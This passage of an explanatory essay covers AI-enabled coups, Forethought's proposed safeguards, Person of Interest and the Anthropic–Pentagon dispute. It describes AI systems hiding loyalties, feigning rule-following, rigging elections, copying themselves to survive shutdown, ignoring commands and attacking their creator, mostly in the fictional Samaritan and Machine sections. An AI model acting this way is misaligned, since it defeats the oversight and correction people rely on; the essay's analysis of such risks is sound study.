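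Plotters in a traditional military coup could also use AI. In another scenario, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. A small group of officers hacks it so that it tells everyone at the same moment that the coup has the army's support and has already succeeded. The adviser serves the same purpose as the radio station in Singh's account, but it addresses each officer privately. It might work better than radio, because everyone hears the same broadcast, whereas an adviser could give each officer the argument most likely to keep that officer quiet.

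Backsliding seems the most likely of the three routes to begin, since it needs the least new technology and has the most precedents. It also takes the longest, and voters, judges and officials have many chances to reverse it, whereas a coup with military AI would leave them hardly any.

People may lose control of their country without anything that looks like a coup. Hadshar described such a scenario to 80,000 Hours. Elections continue, and the candidate who promises people the most money wins. People accept this because they are getting rich. Behind the scenes, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone believes. This is close to what the Omegas achieve in Tegmark's tale, and a law against coups would not apply to it.

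### The 23% estimate

The 2025 report gave no overall probability, but Forethought's newsletter has since published one. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), posted on LessWrong on November 26 by an author who uses the name nonplus, estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives this century and that the alignment problem is solved.

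Heads of government play a part in most of that 23%. In one of the two likeliest routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of its democratic rivals in AI. In the other, the leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total risk. This figure is low mainly because governments can notice when one of their own companies is gaining too much power and step in.

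Forethought argues that a coup in the country with the best AI might be enough to control the future, because that country could come to dominate all the others by developing new weapons, growing its economy much faster, or stopping them from building powerful AI. An autocrat who already commands a state would not need a coup and would only have to win the AI race. Safeguards inside democracies would not stop this, and could make it more likely if they slowed the democracies' AI development.

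The partnership between a president and a company is worrying for a different reason. It removes the main obstacle each of them faces, which is the other. Without it, the government could stop the company, and the company could refuse to build what a would-be dictator needs.

The 23% figure is a rough estimate. The ranges around the figures are wide, and nonplus describes the numbers as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model based on more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can expose inconsistencies between the guesses, but it can't show that they are right. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total because it rests on an argument about who can stop whom, which readers can check for themselves.

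The 23% also applies only if both assumptions hold. Someone who thought there was an even chance of that would count about 11.5% (0.5 × 0.23) for those cases, then add something for the cases where an assumption fails. For example, if alignment fails without anyone noticing, people could still seize power and later lose it to their own AI.

### Rules for machines that might be asked to help

Forethought wants AI companies to write rules against helping with coups into the documents that define how their models behave. These rules would require models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone get around a company's security or plant a secret loyalty in an AI system. Secret loyalties need their own rule because planting one may not be illegal. Forethought also wants contracts to keep governments from using AI to benefit a political party.

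Forethought proposes that no single person should command enough armed machines to stage a coup. Junior officers could each control a small group, so that a general would still need their cooperation. Alternatively, large groups could act only when several people approved, perhaps with a court able to veto the order. More tentatively, Forethought suggests forbidding autonomous weapons to fire on their own country's citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down an uprising. It also proposes a remote off switch that doesn't rely on the machines' judgement.

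Training AI to obey the law is harder than it sounds, especially in a constitutional crisis, when each side accuses the other of breaking it. If the AI follows the intent of the people who wrote its rules, they may have intended something that nobody else can find in the text. If it defers to a committee or a court, that body could seize power. An army today would probably ignore a supreme court that declared itself the government, but an AI trained to defer to the court might not. If the AI relies on its own reading, someone may find a loophole. Forethought doesn't choose between these options, but recommends testing models on an enormous number of difficult cases, including absurd ones. This would help, but the tests may well miss the kind of crisis that actually occurs.

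A second difficulty is that much of the work in a coup looks innocent. People look for weaknesses in software to repair them as well as to exploit them, and a request for help with lobbying usually has no hidden purpose. A model that refused everything suspicious would be nearly useless. Forethought therefore recommends allowing many ambiguous requests but keeping records of them, so that reviewers can compare each request with the official duties of the person who made it.

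### Audits, shared access and rival suppliers

A model might only pretend to follow its rules, so Forethought calls for outside auditors to look for hidden aims, with full access to the model's inner workings and training data. It also recommends that companies divide development between teams, have several people review the code, and store a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that later tampering can be detected. These measures have to bind the most senior executives, since they are the most likely culprits. A separate team should then try to defeat all these safeguards under realistic conditions.

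*The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that on September 29, 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House, which President Trump also signed. It leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives the reports or can impose penalties. This falls well short of Forethought's proposals, which accept internal audits as a second-best option if a company won't give outsiders full access, but still call for external auditors to have at least limited access. A board audit is especially weak against secret loyalties, because the person under suspicion may have chosen some of the board's members.

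Sharing access addresses a different danger, that one group could easily outwit the rest because it has better AI. But terrorists and foreign enemies might also get whatever a company shares, so Forethought treats each capability differently. It would make strategic advice from AI available to the public wherever possible, or at least to all the political parties. It would give hacking tools first to the people who protect important systems, under supervision. It wouldn't share weapons research widely, but would have several branches of government oversee it. Forethought's firmest advice is never to let just one person or group have a dangerous capability.

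Governments should also buy military AI from several companies, so that corrupting one of them isn't enough to stage a coup. This works only if the companies are independent. If five robot makers all use the same company's AI to design their products, that AI could corrupt every design.

For the same reasons, Forethought opposes merging AI development into a single national project unless other dangers make it necessary. People inside the project would know far more about hiding loyalties than anyone outside it, and there would be no comparable AI to check its work. But a single project could end a reckless race between companies, and it might protect its models better from theft. If a government goes ahead anyway, Forethought wants legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the project.

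### Could anyone stop it?

The obvious objection to the corporate scenarios is that governments can stop companies. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to take over its country, though American fruit companies helped arrange coups in poor countries. He gives two reasons why arms manufacturers have not done so. Weapons need soldiers, who belong to the army and are committed to the law, and the manufacturers would all have to conspire. AI could weaken both protections, since autonomous weapons need no soldiers and one company's AI might design all the weapons.

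Even so, the objection is strong, and nonplus largely accepts it. Washington showed in June 2026 that it could cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models within days. But the objection holds only if the government wants to stop the company. A president could also use the power to shut down an AI company to control it, and the more a country relies on that power for protection, the more it matters who the president is. Forethought's answer is that contracts between companies and governments should give both a veto over especially dangerous projects.

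Sceptics can also say that the whole analysis rests on AI that doesn't exist, as Forethought conceded in 2025. It cited the heads of several AI companies, who expected human-level AI within about a decade, and a survey of researchers whose combined forecasts ranged from 2047 to 2116 depending on the definition. The objection has since weakened, at least for hacking, though not for robot soldiers. Görgen notes that OpenAI has confirmed that its agents got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The scenarios that depend on hacking, surveillance and paperwork therefore deserve more urgent attention than those with drones over the capital, and they are also the ones that resemble ordinary backsliding.

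The hardest objection to answer is that a leader powerful enough to attempt a coup could simply remove the safeguards. Forethought admits that this might happen but offers several replies. A government can't rewrite a contract with a company on its own. If a leader abolishes shared decision-making, the people who lose their share have a reason to resist. Safeguards that add little burden are harder to remove than burdensome ones, because nobody can plausibly complain that they slow the work down. Forethought also argues that even powerful people should support safeguards now, while they don't know who will be in a position to seize power.

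That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a president or the head of a leading AI company has a fairly good idea of who might be in that position. It applies better to the thousands of legislators, officers, engineers and investors who have influence today and almost no chance of ending up among the 25.

Forethought's best reply concerns people who would never set out to overthrow a government but might do it if they already had the means. A determined dictator may remove an audit, but an executive who is merely tempted has to do something visible and hard to explain before a coup becomes a real option. By Singh's logic, visible steps are dangerous for a plotter because they warn everyone else while the outcome is still in doubt and people can refuse without expecting to be alone.

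## Person of Interest and its two surveillance machines

Plotters are safest when nobody knows they are trying to take power. *Person of Interest*, a CBS crime series that ran from 2011 to 2016, spends its last two seasons on a takeover that hardly any Americans notice. An AI called Samaritan rigs an election, deceives the officials who think they run it, and has people killed. The small group fighting it takes instructions from another AI that, like Samaritan, watches everyone.

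### From Batman's phones to the Machine

The series grew out of a device in *The Dark Knight* (2008), a Batman film that Jonathan Nolan wrote with his brother Christopher. To find the Joker, Batman turns a whole city's mobile phones into a surveillance system. His engineer, Lucius Fox, objects that this is too much power, agrees to use the system once and then destroys it. According to Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan’s ‘Person of Interest’ predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025), Nolan realised that only neural networks could process so much data, but the films had no room for the idea. They also had no room for ordinary crimes, because Batman was always fighting supervillains. For television, Nolan divided Batman's character between a reclusive billionaire and a damaged vigilante.

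In Person of Interest, a billionaire programmer named Harold Finch builds an AI for the American government after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The AI, which he calls the Machine, predicts planned killings from the National Security Agency's data, including phone calls, emails and camera footage. The government wants to know only about terrorism, so Finch programs the Machine to put all other cases on an "irrelevant" list and delete it each night. Officials later arrange a bombing to keep the Machine secret, and it kills Finch's business partner, Nathan Ingram. Finch then hires John Reese, a former CIA officer, to help him save the people on the irrelevant list.

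Most early episodes are about one such rescue. The team later grows to include Lionel Fusco, a formerly corrupt detective; Sameen Shaw, who used to kill terrorists for the government; and Root, a hacker who worships the Machine and eventually speaks for it.

### A closed system and an open one

For each case, the Machine gives Reese and Finch only a person's social security number, without revealing whether that person is the likely victim or the likely killer. A nine-digit number can take a billion values, so it carries about 30 bits of information (log₂ 10⁹ ≈ 30), roughly as much as four typed letters. Reese and Finch have to work out the rest by following the person around.

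The show's makers chose this design because they wondered what would stop officials from using such a system against their rivals. In Smithsonian Magazine's *How TV's "Person of Interest" Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society*, they compare the Machine to Gmail, which people accept because they believe a computer will read their messages and a human won't. The comparison overstates Gmail's privacy. A company can change its policy, and police with a warrant can read someone's email, whereas an official can't get the Machine to answer a question about a senator or a former wife.

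The closed design is a good defence against snooping, but it makes mistakes harder to catch. Shaw spent years killing people whose numbers came from a source she knew nothing about, with no way to check the evidence against them. The secrecy also gives officials a reason to kill anyone who finds out, as they killed Ingram. The design therefore protects people much better if the Machine never identifies them.

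Samaritan began as a competing project at the National Security Agency. Its designer, Arthur Claypool, had studied with Finch, and Congress cancelled the project when Finch finished first. Samaritan's operators can point it at anyone and see what it sees. Its screens label people by how far their behaviour deviates from what it classifies as normal. Reason's *Man vs. Machine vs. Machine* describes it as dividing everyone into assets and threats to its own existence. Real security agencies would probably prefer Samaritan, since officers want to look up suspects. The police platform in Xinjiang allowed such searches and also sent officers unrequested alerts.

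### How Samaritan comes to power

Decima Technologies, a private intelligence firm run by former British spy John Greer, gets hold of the cancelled Samaritan program. Greer still needs the government's surveillance data and its permission to switch Samaritan on.

In the episode "Death Benefit", the Machine sends the team the number of a congressman, McCourt, whose support would help Samaritan get started. The team gradually realises that the Machine wants McCourt killed rather than protected. Finch refuses to take part in a murder, and Reese and Shaw leave McCourt alive.

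Greer has meanwhile been creating a reason for the government to want Samaritan. In 2010, he spoke anonymously through a television in a warehouse to recruit Peter Collier, an angry young man, into Vigilance, a group that fights surveillance and later kills people. Collier doesn't know that Greer recruited him, or that he has spent years helping the company he most wants to destroy.

The third season ends with "Deus Ex Machina", which CBS broadcast in May 2014. Vigilance kidnaps several officials and puts them on trial for spying on the public, in what Collier believes is a worldwide broadcast. He shoots a presidential adviser. To save the woman known only as Control, who runs the government's side of the programme, Finch admits that he built the Machine. But Decima has diverted the broadcast to an office across town, so the public sees none of it. Greer tells Collier the truth. A bomb then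 destroys the building, Vigilance gets the blame, and Greer has Collier killed.

Two of Samaritan's servers have been waiting for official approval. Senator Ross Garrison, who oversees the programme and has just survived the trial, sees the explosion and tells Greer to switch Samaritan on. Samaritan immediately identifies the remaining members of Vigilance, and police officers kill them. It then asks Greer for instructions. He answers, "What, my dear Samaritan, are your commands for us?" Samaritan replies on the screen that it is calculating a response.

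People are in command until Samaritan asks Greer for orders and he declines to give any. By then, Greer has tricked a government into giving his company *exclusive access* to the best surveillance AI, one of the dangers Forethought identifies. His refusal hands that power to Samaritan, so the result is an AI takeover even though Samaritan never had to seize anything. Garrison, who thinks he has hired a contractor, doesn't know that this conversation took place.

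Congress had already stopped Samaritan once and could have done so again. The Machine judged that the team could also stop it, by killing McCourt. Reese and Shaw behave much as Kwak Jong-keun did in Seoul, and Samaritan comes to power partly as a result, which makes the story awkward for anyone who relies on people refusing immoral orders. Still, a country where a secret computer orders the killing of elected politicians would not be much safer.

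Garrison had a better chance than anyone to stop Greer's plan, which depended on an official making a permanent decision within minutes of an explosion. He could have done it without killing anybody, simply by waiting. He, Control and Finch had all been in that courtroom, and an inquiry of a few weeks might have uncovered Decima's part in the attack.

### A governor, and a test for officials

In "Prophets", early in the fourth season, a pollster called Simon Lee predicts that New York's governor will win re-election by 52% to 48%. Instead, the challenger, Michelle Perez, wins by the same margin. Samaritan has altered the data, so Lee is right when he insists that someone rigged the vote.

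Finch's team decides to force Perez out by threatening to reveal that she once worked as an escort. Before they can, she collapses and dies at a public event, killed by one of Samaritan's agents. Her running mate, Nick Dawson, becomes governor, and Greer arranges to meet him. This seemingly roundabout way to choose a governor hides the motive well, because anyone who suspected fraud would investigate Perez, who gained from it.

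Lee is still in danger because he won't stop asking questions. Finch visits him under a false name and falsely persuades him that his polling was wrong, after which Samaritan stops treating him as a threat. This saves Lee's life but makes Samaritan's fraud harder to expose. A hand count might have been a less dangerous remedy, since New York's voters mark paper ballots and counting them by hand would have given Lee evidence that didn't depend on any computer.

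By "YHWH", the fourth-season finale, even Control is worried. She is officially in charge of Samaritan, but she discovers that it has forged a memo in her name. She also finds signs of a terrorist attack planned for May 6. Garrison refuses to shut Samaritan down because he can't believe that Decima would attack the country. So Control confronts Greer at gunpoint, convinced that the target is the Supreme Court, which is about to hear a surveillance case.

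No attack was coming, and Samaritan had laid the clues to find out what Control would do. Greer's men take her away and kill the agent who helped her. The same day, Samaritan's operatives shoot two crime bosses, one of them fatally, as part of what Greer calls the Correction, a purge of people Samaritan considers obstacles to a better society. Control fails the test because she is observant and good at her job. Samaritan deals with the *loyalty-competence trade-off* as many human dictators have, by getting rid of the able subordinate.

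The episode also exposes a flaw in the open design. Samaritan can show its users whatever it sees, but once it has plans of its own, it can also omit or invent information. Despite the access her position gives her, Control understands less than a suspicious outsider would.

Samaritan still needs a lot of people, since it has no robots. It uses Decima's gunmen, police officers on its payroll and recruits such as Jeff Blackwell, a former convict who needs work. Most receive instructions for one task at a time. If enough of them refused, Samaritan would be in serious trouble, but few know that their tasks are part of anything larger.

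### The world without the Machine

In the final season, Finch steals a computer virus called Ice-9, which can destroy Samaritan but would also destroy the Machine and much of the world's computing equipment. Samaritan has at least one human follower, Greer, whom it doesn't need to pay or deceive. He traps himself in a room with Finch and dies trying to kill him.

While Finch hesitates over the virus in the episode ".exe", the Machine shows him a simulation of a world in which he never built it. Ingram is alive there, but Reese is dead, and somebody has built Samaritan anyway, with Root working for it. The simulation comforts Finch, who has begun to think all the deaths are his fault. It also resembles the excuse Tegmark's Omegas give themselves, that someone worse would have done it if they hadn't. The evidence comes from the Machine, which Finch is about to destroy. The series treats the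 simulation as honest, and the Machine does let him go ahead, but Finch has no way to check it.

The virus doesn't destroy every copy of Samaritan. In the last episode, Samaritan has hidden a copy of itself in a bank vault, and when Finch and Reese infect that one, it sends another to a satellite. Reese stays on a roof to transmit a copy of the Machine after it, knowing that a missile is on its way, and dies there. The Machine's copy destroys Samaritan's. A week later, the authorities have contained Ice-9 and Garrison is publicly taking the blame. The Machine is back, and Shaw answers its call at a payphone on a New York street.

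People reverse Samaritan's takeover, but only with the help of a second AI of similar ability and a virus that wrecks computers around the world, and several people die. They put nothing in Samaritan's place. No court or legislature decides whether the surviving AI should go on watching the country, and the public still doesn't know what it is.

### Did Finch's teaching make the difference?

Root says in "Prophets" that the difference between the Machine and Samaritan is Finch himself, and the series largely supports this view. The Machine protects human freedom because Finch spent years teaching it to value people. Samaritan manages humanity like livestock because it had no such teacher.

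The flashbacks in the same episode make this harder to believe. They take place in the last three months of 2001, during Finch's first attempts to start the Machine. One version adds code to itself and claims that Finch wrote it. The next breaks into Ingram's computer and ignores Finch's commands until he pulls the plug. After Finch refuses to let a third version out, it sets fire to a server to use up the oxygen in the room and kill him. Finch concludes that he has to teach the Machine to care.

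The same well-meaning programmer produced three dangerous systems in a row. He survived because he had kept them isolated and could shut them down. His method has a weakness that the series doesn't explore. If he deletes every version that misbehaves and keeps the first one that doesn't, he could equally end up with an AI that cares about people or one that has learned not to misbehave in front of him.

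Much of what the finished Machine does would look alarming in any other AI. It secretly arranges to be removed from the government's site, and later turns out to have spread itself through the electrical grid, where no one, including Finch, can switch it off. It recruits agents who don't know whom they work for. It asks for the murder of a congressman. Viewers forgive all this because they trust the Machine's motives, but a Samaritan still hiding its intentions might have done the same things.

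The comparison is also an unfair test of teaching because the two systems differ in many other ways. The Machine gives out numbers, and Samaritan takes requests. The Machine's users include a man who hates violence, while Samaritan's include an intelligence firm that blew up a building. Isolating the effect of the teaching would require Finch to raise an open system or Greer to raise a closed one. The series comes closest to such a test when Samaritan asks Greer what to do. Samaritan might have accepted a decent answer, so Greer's wish to be ruled may explain as much about it as Finch's absence does.

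These objections still allow the weaker claim that an AI's values matter a great deal once it has escaped human command, because nothing else restrains it. This is one reason real developers try to instil values, as Anthropic does with the constitution it wrote for Claude. But relying on the character of the person who teaches an AI also concentrates power. Finch is an unelected billionaire who chose in private what sort of mind would watch several hundred million people. The series presents him as trustworthy because he is kind and hates the responsibility, but a good king could have both qualities and power would still be concentrated in him.

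### A takeover nobody notices

Nolan and Greg Plageman, who ran the series with him, explained their aims in an interview during the fourth season, published as io9's *Forget Skynet*. The title refers to the AI in the *Terminator* films, which reveals itself by starting a nuclear war. Nolan said he preferred to ask, "What if it already happened?" Orwell's novel was a constant influence on the series, but Nolan thought its world was so strange that readers could distance themselves from it. *Person of Interest* is set in a New York familiar to its viewers.

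Samaritan's subjects don't know it exists, so they don't hide their opinions out of fear, as Big Brother's subjects do. This gives Samaritan much better information about what people think, but it can't use the fear of being watched to control them.

According to Nolan, people wouldn't suspect an AI even if it interfered with markets and politics. They used to blame the gods for the weather and now know better, so they would be reluctant to believe that an invisible hand was arranging their lives. He added that they have heard so many conspiracy theories that they might dismiss a real conspiracy. The second explanation is more convincing, because plenty of people are happy to believe in invisible hands, and a true warning is easy to overlook among the false ones. When Simon Lee says that someone rigged the election, he sounds like any other pollster whose forecast was wrong.

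The number of people who know about Samaritan is a bigger problem for the idea. Samaritan relies on secrecy, unlike the defence computer Colossus, which relies on open threats, and secrets get harder to keep as more people share them. By the fourth season Greer, Decima's senior staff, Finch's team and a few others know, and Control knows enough to be dangerous. Samaritan protects the secret by telling most of its agents very little and killing people who learn too much. That might work for a while, but each murder could start a new investigation.

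Nolan and Plageman also expected more than one AI. Plageman explained that nobody knew whether a real one would have morals, so they invented one that did and one whose intentions were doubtful. Nolan pointed out that life on Earth appeared in many forms and thought AI might too. The ending depends on there being a second AI, since the team could not have beaten Samaritan without the Machine. But if both AIs had been like Samaritan, competition between them might only have decided which one ruled.

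Nolan has since emphasised a different danger. In a 2024 interview quoted by Semafor, he predicted that AI's manipulation of social media and public opinion would be a disaster, and added, "I'm afraid of humans misusing or being misled by these technologies." He contrasted this with fear of a robot like the one Evan Rachel Wood plays in his later series *Westworld*. His view hasn't changed much, since people commit nearly every crime in the plot of *Person of Interest* before Greer puts his question to Samaritan. Officials bomb a ferry terminal to keep a secret, and a company invents a terrorist group to win a contract.

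### Reception after Snowden

For the show's first two years, most viewers could enjoy the Machine as a clever invention. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave journalists documents that revealed how much data the agency was collecting. Truthdig's *This TV Show Predicted NSA Surveillance* pointed out that the series had already featured a character like him. In the first-season episode "No Good Deed", Henry Peck, a young analyst at the agency, discovers the Machine, and his government tries to kill him.

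The resemblance helped the show's reputation, but it was limited. Gizmodo's *Person of Interest is making political science fiction* observed that Snowden could simply copy the files because security was so poor. In the series, everyone is far more competent. The surveillance system is accurate, intelligence officers stop terrorists, and the opposition is organised. Gizmodo was also rightly reluctant to compare Snowden, who gave documents to reporters, with Collier, who shoots people.

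*Person of Interest* was the fifth most watched programme in the United States in the 2012–13 season, Semafor reports, but few critics paid it much attention. Those who did disagreed about its politics. Reason, a libertarian magazine, said it offered countless examples of the folly of letting a government trade freedom for security. BuzzFeed's Kate Aurthur called it "the most subversive show on television," while some scholars thought it was closer to an advertisement for surveillance.

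### Does the series make surveillance seem ordinary?

Grondin and Hogue argue in their *Television & New Media* article, *Person of Interest as Media Technology of Surveillance*, that the series adds to the hype about big data and makes surveillance banal. In their view, it could have explored the politics of automated surveillance thoroughly but does not, because it is uncritical about AI's ability to detect threats.

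They are right that a real system would struggle to match the Machine's accuracy. Its numbers always lead to someone who is in danger or dangerous. During the show's run, New York had about 8.3 million people and roughly 400 murders a year. With the 99% accuracy that Anastasopoulos and Lian assumed in their example about dissidents, a system would flag about 396 real victims a year and 83,000 people who would not be murdered. Only about one in 210 of those flagged would be a real victim, so a team that investigated one person a week would find someone to save about once every four years. The rest of the time, Reese would follow and photograph strangers and break into their homes for no reason.

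The series hides most of the harm of surveillance by leaving out these false alarms. Viewers see a man with a camera outside someone's window and know that he is there to help. The plot also discredits opponents of surveillance. The members of Vigilance, the main group that objects to it on principle, turn out to be murderers whom a surveillance company has been using all along. In the last scene, the Machine resumes watching pedestrians through the city's cameras, and the audience is supposed to be relieved.

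But the series also shows the dangers of surveillance. MediaCommons' *Terror TV and Person of Interest* criticises the series for fetishising data mining, yet finds its picture of inescapable surveillance "anything but sanguine". The team often mistakes victims for killers and killers for victims, which at least shows that being identified by the Machine doesn't prove guilt. Samaritan also harms people when it works as intended. Engineers can't answer this criticism by improving accuracy, since a more accurate Samaritan would have found Finch sooner.

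The charge is strongest against the first two seasons. From the third season onwards, the series portrays power with much more suspicion, but it still offers viewers a choice between a good watcher and a bad one, without seriously exploring the option of having no such machine.

### What a story can do to its audience

Grondin and Hogue's argument is about what the series represents, not whether it made any viewer more comfortable with surveillance. The closest evidence on that question comes from experiments with other stories. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) tested whether dystopian fiction changes political attitudes. The first experiment recruited 272 American adults online, the second 408 students from 28 colleges, and the third 293 students at one university.

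In each experiment, Jones and Paris assigned people at random to one of three groups. One group read about 1,700 words of *The Hunger Games*, in which a government makes children fight to the death on television, and watched 18 minutes of clips from the films. A control group answered the questions without seeing any of this. The third group saw something different in each experiment: another dystopian story called *Divergent*, car crashes and fistfights from the *Fast & Furious* films, or news about real anti-government protests in Thailand.

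Participants then rated how far various actions are justified against a government that people perceive as unjust, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). These are the average ratings across all three experiments:

| Action | After *The Hunger Games* | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 73 | 74 |
| Property damage | 34 | 28 |
| Cyber-attacks | 34 | 30 |
| Violent protest | 27 | 21 |
| Armed rebellion | 27 | 20 |

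People who had seen the story were more willing to justify every action except civil disobedience, which most people accepted anyway. *Divergent* had a similar effect on attitudes to violence. The *Fast & Furious* clips didn't, so violent images alone are probably not the cause, as Jones and Paris explain in a summary for the political science site Good Authority. They also found no evidence for the common belief that such stories make people trust politicians less. Only two of 973 participants guessed what the researchers were looking for, so it's unlikely that people were trying to please them.

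The effects are modest, and Jones and Paris measured them right after the clips. Even after *The Hunger Games*, the average participant rated armed rebellion much closer to "never" than to "always". In the third experiment on its own, the five-point gap between the story and the control group was small enough to be due to chance. Jones and Paris think it very unlikely that fiction alone would lead people to break things.

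Their results make Grondin and Hogue's concern more plausible in one respect, by showing that a short piece of fiction can shift opinions about a real political question, apparently toward the story's own moral. *The Hunger Games* is about a girl who inspires a justified rebellion, and its audience came to view rebellion slightly more favorably. If *Person of Interest* has a similar effect, viewers who have watched dozens of rescues might become slightly more favorable toward the cameras that made them possible.

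But none of the experiments tested that. They used stories about young rebels fighting an openly brutal government, not a hidden AI that saves people. They also used a few minutes of clips rather than a series that viewers followed for up to five years. The researchers' list of attitudes includes the importance of surveillance as an issue, but the tables in their appendix give no result for it. Other research they mention found that science fiction about killer robots didn't change the general public's view of autonomous weapons, though it seemed to influence people who consume a lot of science fiction.

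Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could show one group a typical rescue from the first season, another group "YHWH" and a third group neither, then ask everyone how far they would trust a police system that flagged a stranger as dangerous. If Grondin and Hogue are right, the first group should trust it most. The second group's answers would be more interesting, because "YHWH" might make people wary of all such systems, or only of those not built by someone like Finch.

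## The American state and the companies that supply its AI

Finch decides on his own that officials will get only a number from the Machine. Real suppliers usually ask for much weaker limits, and they ask openly, in a contract. In early 2026 the Pentagon rejected even these, excluding Anthropic from its supply chain after the company insisted on keeping two limits.

### Limits that agencies left out

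In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency began developing Total Information Awareness under a retired admiral, John Poindexter. The programme assumed that people preparing a terrorist attack leave traces in ordinary records, such as plane tickets, bank transfers and visa applications, and that software searching them all together could find the pattern. It caused an outcry that autumn. Congress restricted its use against Americans and in September 2003 cut off its funding, although journalists later found that some of the tools had moved to the National Security Agency (NSA).

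A few NSA engineers, including William Binney, had already built a system with an internal limit. ThinThread encrypted Americans' identities until an analyst had legal grounds to see them. The Baltimore Sun reported in 2006 that the agency rejected ThinThread but, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, used its phone-record analysis without the encryption. Finch's limit lasts longer mainly because nobody in the government can open the Machine and remove it.

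In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. A law passed after the September 11 attacks let the government demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation, and in 2006 its lawyers had persuaded a secret court that practically everyone's phone records could count as relevant. The public could not contest that interpretation for seven years. A federal appeals court rejected it in 2015, and Congress ended the bulk collection a month later. So when the Pentagon asked AI companies to permit "all lawful uses", the companies had good reason to wonder who would decide what was lawful.

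### Visa holders' posts and immigrants' addresses

Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department was using AI to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas. Under the programme, called "Catch and Revoke", officials could cancel the visas of those the search identified. American law gives the Secretary of State wide discretion over visas, but the First Amendment also protects the speech of foreigners living in the country. In September 2025 William Young, a federal judge in Boston, ruled that officials had violated the amendment by targeting foreign students and academics for pro-Palestinian speech.

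AI may have mattered less in those cases than the early reports suggested. An immigration official testified that analysts had worked through more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that lists pro-Palestinian activists. People can review that many names without AI. But in August 2025 the State Department said it was reviewing all 55 million foreigners who held American visas. At half an hour per person, reading their posts would take about 15,000 officers a full year (55 million × 0.5 hours / 1,800 hours per officer). Software would make it feasible to read everyone's posts, whether or not the department has done so.

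Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses software to decide where to send its officers. In April 2025 it agreed to pay the data company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system for choosing whom to deport first, tracking who has left, and organising removals. 404 Media reported in January 2026 on another Palantir tool, ELITE, which shows possible targets on a map, with a file on each person and a score for how likely they are to live at the address. Agents also use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, which compares a person's face with about 200 million images. According to a government document that 404 Media obtained, people can't refuse the scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of American citizens.

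Older laws only partly limit these systems. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how agencies share records, but it has a broad exception for "routine use" and covers only citizens and permanent residents. Congress had passed no general law on facial recognition when ICE agents started scanning faces. Unlike the police in Xinjiang, ICE answers to courts that can rule against it. Young ruled against the government, but by then some people had already spent weeks in detention.

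### Two restrictions in a contract

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed and mostly undisputed history of what followed. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could select and attack a target by itself. The Pentagon didn't treat these terms as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

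That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI had enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it disagreed.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, gave a more alarming account of the talks. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to phone the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the capture of Venezuela's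 president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood, and Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection to that use.

On February 24 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk or to make it supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

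On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened the company with criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and forbade military contractors to do any business with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic received the formal designation on March 4. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, saying "we are very close here."

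### Two courts and two definitions of risk

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The law before the California court covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system. The law before the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" an information-technology product. A company that openly refuses to remove a restriction fits the second wording much more easily than the first, because it is hard to describe such a company as an adversary subverting a system.

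Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on August 27. The evidence in her court showed that once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what people ask it. The company could not enforce its two restrictions, because they existed only in the contract. By then the government's remaining argument was that it didn't trust Anthropic. It had largely dropped its claim about hidden access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

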